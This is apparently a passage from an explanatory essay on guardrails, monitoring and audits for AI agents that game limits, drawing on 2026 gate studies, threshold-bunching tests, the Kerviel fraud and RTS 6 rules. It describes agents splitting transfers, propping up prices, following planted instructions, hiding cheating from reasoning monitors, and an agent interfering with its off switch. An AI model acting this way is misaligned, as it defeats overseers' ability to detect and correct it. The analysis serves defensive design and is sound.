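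Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analysed when uncertainty does more than this. In their model, a worker does two tasks, and only the worker knows which one takes less effort. The employer wants a balance of both. If the employer publishes a linear pay rate for each task, no set of contracts gets both types of worker, those who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier, to put effort into both tasks.

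The employer can instead announce that a coin toss will decide which task pays more. A worker who dislikes risk will then divide their effort more evenly, to earn a reasonable amount either way. In some conditions this beats every published linear scheme, but the employer has to pay the worker more to accept the uncertainty. The coin toss does worse than a published scheme if the worker cares too little about risk or has no private information, or if the employer has little need for balanced effort across the tasks.

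Randomising relies on the agent being risk-averse, but developers commonly train AI agents to maximise average reward. Suppose the firm tosses a coin to decide whether to value the bonds at the last traded price or at an independent dealer's price. Such an agent still has reason to spend $4,000 propping up the last traded price for a 50 percent chance of saving $300,000. If the firm instead checks both prices and uses the lower one, propping up the traded price gains nothing. Randomising makes more sense when the firm can't afford to check both. Ederer and colleagues also find that opacity becomes more attractive when the employer can measure only one task.

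Secrecy is also less fair. People willing to follow a rule can't plan for one they don't know, and a random threshold can lead to different results in identical cases. This is easier to defend for a firm's own trading program than for customers asking for refunds. A reasonable compromise is to publish the limit's purpose and the range of possible thresholds, and keep only the threshold drawn each day secret. Legal scholars cited by Ederer and colleagues similarly favor somewhat vague standards, arguing that they are harder to game than precise rules and encourage people to follow the spirit of a contract or tax law.

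### Guardrails that remember earlier actions

Several systems published in 2026 apply these ideas to AI agents by checking each *tool call*, a request by the agent to do something such as send a payment, before it takes effect. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) explains why checking each call separately is not enough. In one collection of attacks, more than 90 percent succeeded because they combined individually harmless calls to produce a harmful result.

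In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that keeps a running total of transfers, with a daily limit of 500. One attack split a larger sum into small transfers, and another tried to raise the limit. The gate judged every case correctly for all five models that produced results. A check that considered each transfer alone scored 50 percent for four of the models and 98.3 percent for the fifth. Another AI model, used as a judge, scored from 43.3 to 100 percent.

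The gate's calculation took under half a millisecond and the AI judge took about 15 seconds, but the gate's figure excludes the other steps in the process. Wu and colleagues present the test as an illustration. As with EAIR's repaired system, the perfect score mainly shows that the gate worked as designed.

Company policies are usually written documents, which someone has to turn into rules a program can enforce. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates most of this work. A language model reads each sentence of a policy and proposes rules using a fixed list of conditions. It does this five times, and the system keeps the rules that a majority of attempts agree on. An ordinary program then looks for rules that can't work. For example, the model turned an instruction to identify customers before doing anything else into a rule that blocked every tool, including those used to identify customers.

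Yu and colleagues measured the results with a separate set of handwritten rules. In simulated airline customer service, the share of the agent's changes to bookings and other records that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent. In a retail version, it fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent. The improvement was smaller in retail mostly because the system had failed to turn parts of the policy into rules, so it neither enforced those parts nor flagged that they were missing.

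They also tested the gate against attackers who plant instructions in text that the agent reads. The table shows the results in four settings.

| Setting | Successful attacks, no gate | Successful attacks, with gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, with gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
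| Office work | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The gate made the messaging agent almost useless. Its main rule allowed the agent to contact only people, channels and web addresses that the user had named. Bank customers usually name the person they want to pay, but a messaging assistant often has to act on a link or channel it finds while reading. The gate cannot distinguish this from following an attacker's instruction.

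The banking rules allowed payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, a weakness that the tests couldn't measure. An attacker could become an approved recipient by sending the account a small payment, which would influence the trigger without breaking any rule. Yu and colleagues work for the company that developed the system. They haven't released its code, but they have published the rules it enforced.

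*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that gates that block forbidden actions can raise an agent's success rate, because a forbidden action can leave the records in a state that makes the task impossible to finish. Yu and colleagues report that the study's four handwritten gates raised one small model's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6 to 42 percent.

A gate's benefit depends on what the agent gets wrong. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested a gate that eliminated every violation it could identify from recorded facts, such as whether a passenger had already flown. Across four agents, such violations occurred in 3 to 24 percent of runs. The gate couldn't catch an agent that entered the wrong details or misunderstood what the customer wanted.

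### Whether every patch invites a new loophole

These measures may only send the agent looking for the next gap, as happened when Liu and colleagues patched their simulated regulations.

Rules about totals or sources apply to more cases than most of those patches did. Yu and colleagues' banking test contained nine kinds of attack, and three rules covered all of them. Seven of the nine could be decided by checking whether the user had named the target of the change. An attacker can't pass that check by rewording a planted instruction, because the user's request still won't contain the attacker's account number.

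Wu and colleagues prove a stronger result for the running total. The total starts within the limit, and the gate allows a transfer only if the new total is also within the limit. By induction, no sequence of transfers can push the total over the limit, however the agent divides them. The proof holds only if the gate reads each transfer correctly, the agent can't change the rules or records, and every transfer goes through the gate. It also covers only the rules people thought to write. The agent can still look for an account the gate doesn't count or a danger that no rule mentions.

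A patch can also be worthwhile even if another loophole remains. Suppose the firm blocks the $4,000 late purchase and the next cheapest way to evade the limit costs $50,000. The bond agent will still evade it, because complying costs $200,000. But if further patches raise the cost of evasion above $200,000, the agent will hold fewer bonds. The firm has to keep checking for cheaper loopholes, since a more capable agent may find one.

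The firm can also reduce what the agent gains by evading the limit. If it gave the agent a fiftieth as many bonds and scaled the loss limit down to match, complying would cost $4,000 instead of $200,000. The late purchase would still cost about $4,000, so the agent would do better to comply if its position were any smaller.

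## Monitoring an agent that adapts to its limits

A firm can close every loophole it knows about and still have an agent that finds another. The firm can't detect this from the threshold readings alone, because they stay below the threshold whether the agent complies or has found a way around the limit. Monitoring is useful when it provides evidence that the measurement that triggers the limit no longer tracks the quantity the limit is meant to protect, for example that the recorded loss has stayed at $900,000 while the true loss has grown.

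### Counting cases just below a threshold

When an agent adjusts its activity to stay under a threshold, its records usually contain too many cases just below the line and too few just above it. Suppose a company lets an AI purchasing agent make payments of less than $1,000 without approval. An auditor can test a year of payments in four steps:

1. Count the payments in $50 bands on both sides of $1,000.
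2. Use the outer bands to estimate how many payments the two middle bands would hold if there were no threshold.
3. Subtract the estimates from the actual counts.
4. Compare the differences with ordinary random variation.

| Size of payment | Actual count | Expected without a threshold | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $900 to $949 | 103 | Used for the estimate | |
| $950 to $999 | 161 | 101 | +60 |
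| $1,000 to $1,049 | 39 | 99 | −60 |
| $1,050 to $1,099 | 97 | Used for the estimate | |

If the payments are independent, a count expected to be 101 typically varies by about 10, the square root of 101. An excess of 60 is far too large to be chance. The shortfall above $1,000 is the same size, which suggests payments that would have been slightly over that amount ended up slightly under it.

Splitting payments leaves a different pattern. If the agent divides each of ten $1,900 payments into two of $950, the band just below the threshold gains 20 payments and the band around $1,900 loses ten. An auditor who checks only the bands next to the threshold would find an excess below it but no matching shortfall above it.

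The excess may also have an innocent explanation. Sellers often set prices such as $999. Five suppliers that each charge a fixed $975 a month would account for all 60 extra payments over a year, and those payments would not be independent. The agent may also have bought a $980 laptop instead of a $1,020 one to avoid the approval process, and that choice does save the company money.

Moving the threshold to $800 would distinguish between some of these explanations, because the $999 prices and the $975 contracts would not change. But the agent's purchases would shift whether it evaded the limit or bought cheaper laptops, so the auditor would still have to look at what it bought.

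The test is also weak evidence about any single payment. Only about 60 of the 161 payments in the crowded band are there because of the threshold, so a payment picked at random from the band has about a 37 percent chance of being one of them. An agent that divides its payments into much smaller parts leaves no cluster, so the company still needs a running total.

### Recomputing the figure from source records

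Kurady and colleagues described violations made up of individually compliant steps. They propose that a monitor recalculate the quantity that the constraint limits from the original records, and never rely on a figure produced by the process under review.

Suppose the bond agent paid $100 a bond and reports that it holds 400,000 bonds worth $98.50 each, a loss of $600,000. The monitor gets the price from an independent dealer and the number of bonds from the custodian, the institution that holds them for the firm. The dealer bids $97.50 and the custodian has 500,000 bonds, so the loss is $1.25 million.

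The monitor then splits the $650,000 gap into two parts. Valued at the agent's own price, the 100,000 missing bonds account for $150,000. The lower price on all 500,000 bonds accounts for the other $500,000. Investigators can then investigate the missing bonds and the price separately.

A single gap may be an honest mistake, so it matters whether later gaps also favour the agent. If honest errors were independent and equally likely to help or hurt the agent, the chance of ten favourable gaps in a row would be about one in 1,000. But a single out-of-date price can produce the same gap for ten days, and those ten gaps should then count as one observation.

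Société Générale used this method after it discovered Jérôme Kerviel's hidden bets. Its inspectors compared the futures positions in the traders' system with those held at outside institutions and identified 24 false trades that were in the system on 18 January 2008. They couldn't do the same for shares, because the two sets of share records already differed too much for other reasons. A firm that wants to find fraud this way therefore has to keep its records consistent with outside records in normal times.

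Cash payments offered another check on Kerviel's trading. His real futures required deposits, which his false trades could not reduce because they never reached an exchange. In the first 18 days of January 2008, the bank had to add more than €500 million in cash to its deposits five times, compared with once in all of 2007. The department that made the payments checked them against the amounts requested, but nobody was responsible for asking why they were so large. During 2007, the daily payments for gains and losses on his futures were also hard to notice because the bank combined all its traders' payments into one total.

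Even careful recomputation can fail. Kurady and colleagues point out that if a process deletes evidence instead of marking it as excluded, no monitor can reconstruct the original figure. Documents can also be misleading, such as when the same insurance loss appears under two claim numbers. When the rule requires judgement, such as whether an irregularity is serious, the monitor needs its own interpreter. If the agent and the interpreter are language models that reason in similar ways, they may make the same mistake, and comparing their answers will show no discrepancy.

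Ma and colleagues added a standard of evidence to their simulations of AI agents at work. They used the payment ledger, not the agents' messages, to determine whether the agents had exceeded the shared compensation cap. When an AI auditor reported a violation, a program first checked that every cited step existed in the record. A separate assessment then tested whether those steps proved the violation. If they didn't, the report remained a lead.

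### Auditing at random

An agent can prepare for a check it can predict, as Kerviel did for month-end checks. In a random audit, the firm draws a sample of cases only after the agent has acted, then examines those cases in depth.

Let *G* be what the agent gains by evading a limit, *p* the probability of an audit and *F* the penalty if an audit finds the evasion. An agent that cares only about its average result expects to gain *G* − *pF*, so the audits deter it if

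*p* × *F* ≥ *G*.

For the bond agent's late purchase, *G* is $196,000, so with a penalty of $1 million the firm has to audit at least 19.6 percent of cases. If auditors miss half of the evasions they examine, the figure doubles to 39.2 percent. If the firm also takes back the $196,000 whenever it finds an evasion, 16.4 percent is enough when auditors miss nothing. The firm can concentrate audits on cases where evasion would gain more, because smaller gains require lower audit rates. With the $1 million penalty alone, an evasion worth $1,000 requires a rate of only 0.1 percent, and one worth $50,000 requires 5 percent.

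The condition is harder to meet when the penalty is capped. If the firm can impose at most $100,000 and can't recover the gain, the bond agent still gains a net $96,000 even when the firm audits every case. A human trader who can lose only their job is in a similar position once the possible gain is large enough.

It may not be clear what would count as a penalty for an AI agent. The company that runs the agent would pay any fine. The threat of a shutdown deters only an agent that wants to keep running, and such an agent also has a reason to interfere with its off switch. Developers can instead lower the agent's reward during training, but this works only when an audit catches an evasion. Suppose the agent evades the limit in 20 of 1,000 training runs and the developers audit 1 percent of runs at random. There is an 82 percent chance that they catch none of the evasions, in which case the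 size of the penalty makes no difference.

Random audits are worth doing even if they deter nobody, because they measure how often evasion happens. If 300 randomly chosen cases contain no violation, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent, provided the auditors would have recognised one. Investigating alerts can't provide such an estimate, because it leaves out every case that raised no alert.

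### How Kerviel's alerts were closed

The final list in Société Générale's inquiry contains 74 alerts from June 2006 to January 2008. Inspectors linked 39 of them directly to Kerviel's fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten. *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, a trade-press article, gives the often-repeated figure of 93 alerts that the bank failed to follow up.

The staff who handled these alerts rarely broke the bank's procedures. In June 2007, for example, accountants found differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank's records and those of a subsidiary. They asked the operations department for an explanation, as the procedure required, and accepted the answer that someone had entered the wrong trading partner. They didn't tell their superiors. Market-risk staff raised 25 alerts and blamed them on recurring problems with recording trades. They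 informed Kerviel and his managers, then made sure the figures returned to normal.

PwC (2008), the accounting firm that reviewed the bank's controls for its board, concluded that staff had confused resolving a discrepancy with checking whether its explanation was true. Kerviel could therefore influence the trigger for each alert by cancelling the false trade behind it while keeping his real bet.

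Even answers from outside the trading desk could come from Kerviel. A trading assistant in the separate operations division entered almost 15 percent of the false trades. When another department questioned a discrepancy in July 2007, the assistant asked Kerviel for the reason and passed on his answer unchanged. The inquiry left the courts to decide whether the assistant had knowingly helped him.

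The futures exchange Eurex wrote to Société Générale twice in November 2007. Among other things, it asked about the purchase of 6,000 futures contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. The bank's compliance department replied with Kerviel's explanations, which nobody had verified, according to the bank's interim report.

On 18 January 2008, after several days of emails and meetings about eight suspicious trades, a manager suggested calling the bank that Kerviel had named as the other party. Kerviel had supplied a forged email from that bank, but the call revealed that the trade didn't exist.

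Most odd-looking activity is innocent, so the case for making such a call on every alert is clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. After the fraud, inspectors investigated 315 other employees whose trades or circumstances resembled Kerviel's and found that none had used his methods. Checking a random sample of closed alerts would have taken much less work. Of the 39 alerts linked directly to the fraud, 36 came before January 2008. If the bank had reopened one closed alert in ten at random and checked the explanation with an outside source, it would have had about a 98 percent chance of picking at least one of those 36.

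Nobody added up the alerts by trader, either. They were spread over several departments, and Kerviel varied his false trades so that he seldom dealt with the same people. The remedies in Société Générale's *Rapport du Conseil d'administration à l'Assemblée générale* (2008) included limits on gross positions, checks on cancelled trades and better follow-up of alerts. The bank also planned to have staff outside the trading desk calculate the desk's results.

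### When a monitor's score becomes another trigger

Developers who have a monitor that detects bad behaviour will be tempted to train the agent on it, for example by deducting the monitor's score from the reward. This creates a path from the agent's actions through the score to its reward, like the one through the recorded loss. The agent can lower the score by behaving better or by behaving badly in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

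Suppose 100 of 1,000 training runs contain a violation and the monitor catches 80 of them. If training eliminates everything the monitor catches and changes nothing else, 20 violations remain in 920 runs. The true rate has fallen from 10 percent to about 2 percent, but the detected rate has fallen from 8 percent to zero, because every remaining violation is of a kind the monitor misses. The developers can therefore no longer use the monitor to measure how often the agent commits violations. If the undetected violations also earn more reward than honest work, further training will make them more common.

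Recent experiments support this concern. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor reading its written reasoning detected cheating. A moderate amount of this training helped. With more, the model still cheated often, but the monitor detected much less of it. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on near-copies of a test, a similar gap opened between the score and the behaviour it was meant to measure.

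Despite these results, the benefit of training against a monitor may outweigh the loss of information if the monitor misses very little. Developers can also keep a second monitor out of training and use it only to evaluate the finished agent.

The second monitor loses its value if developers keep producing new versions of the agent until one passes. Suppose every version has the same bad habit and the monitor has a 10 percent chance of missing it each time. If the misses are independent, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of 20 versions will pass. Developers who report only the version that passed will have selected for the monitor's error, even though the agent never trained on the monitor's score. They should record every attempt and limit how often they use the second monitor.

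### What regulators require of trading algorithms

The main EU and UK rules on algorithmic trading are the standards known as RTS 6, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. Article 16 requires firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time and generate alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. The trader in charge and a risk function that doesn't report to that trader must both do this monitoring. Firms must also run automated surveillance for market manipulation. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys summarises Article 12 as requiring a kill switch that can immediately withdraw all unexecuted orders. The switch doesn't reverse completed trades, so it limits further losses but leaves the firm with its existing position.

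The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten UK firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran them on an internal server that blocked orders that broke a limit. Surveillance was less consistent. Some firms had not updated their systems as their trading grew, and others had only a few employees to handle a large volume of alerts. Some firms rechecked a random sample of closed alerts, which the FCA listed as good practice, not as a requirement.

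The review relied on the firms' self-assessments and other documents, a data request and meetings, so it is better evidence of their procedures than of what their surveillance would catch. The FCA asked two firms for attestations, or formal statements, to make sure they made progress, according to its response to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

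The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published more detailed guidance in February 2026. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) is not binding, but it explains how national regulators should supervise the existing rules. Several points bear on agents that adapt:

- A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains responsible for it. The firm must be able to monitor, suspend or stop the algorithm without that company's consent.
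- A person who approves each order doesn't take the trading outside the rules if an algorithm chose the price, quantity or timing.
- Firms should consider retesting an algorithm after they retrain it or change its thresholds, alert triggers or kill switch.
- Firms should watch for small changes that add up to a material one without anyone testing the result.

The last point applies a running total to changes in the algorithm itself. If only a "material" change requires a test, a series of small updates can avoid testing, just as small payments avoid approval.

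Neither RTS 6 nor the law behind it deals specifically with AI, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II*, a law firm's summary of the briefing. The EU's AI Act also does not list trading as a high-risk use. Linklaters reports that firms should nevertheless be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. An explanation from the AI system itself would have the same weakness as Kerviel's answers unless someone checked it against other evidence.

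These rules mainly protect markets from manipulation and disorder, while the US market access rule focuses on checks before an order is sent. Surveillance for manipulation might detect the bond agent's late purchase, because the purchase moves a market price. It would be unlikely to flag an agent that split an ordinary position between two internal accounts, since that harms the firm without disturbing the market, so the firm has to look for that kind of evasion itself.
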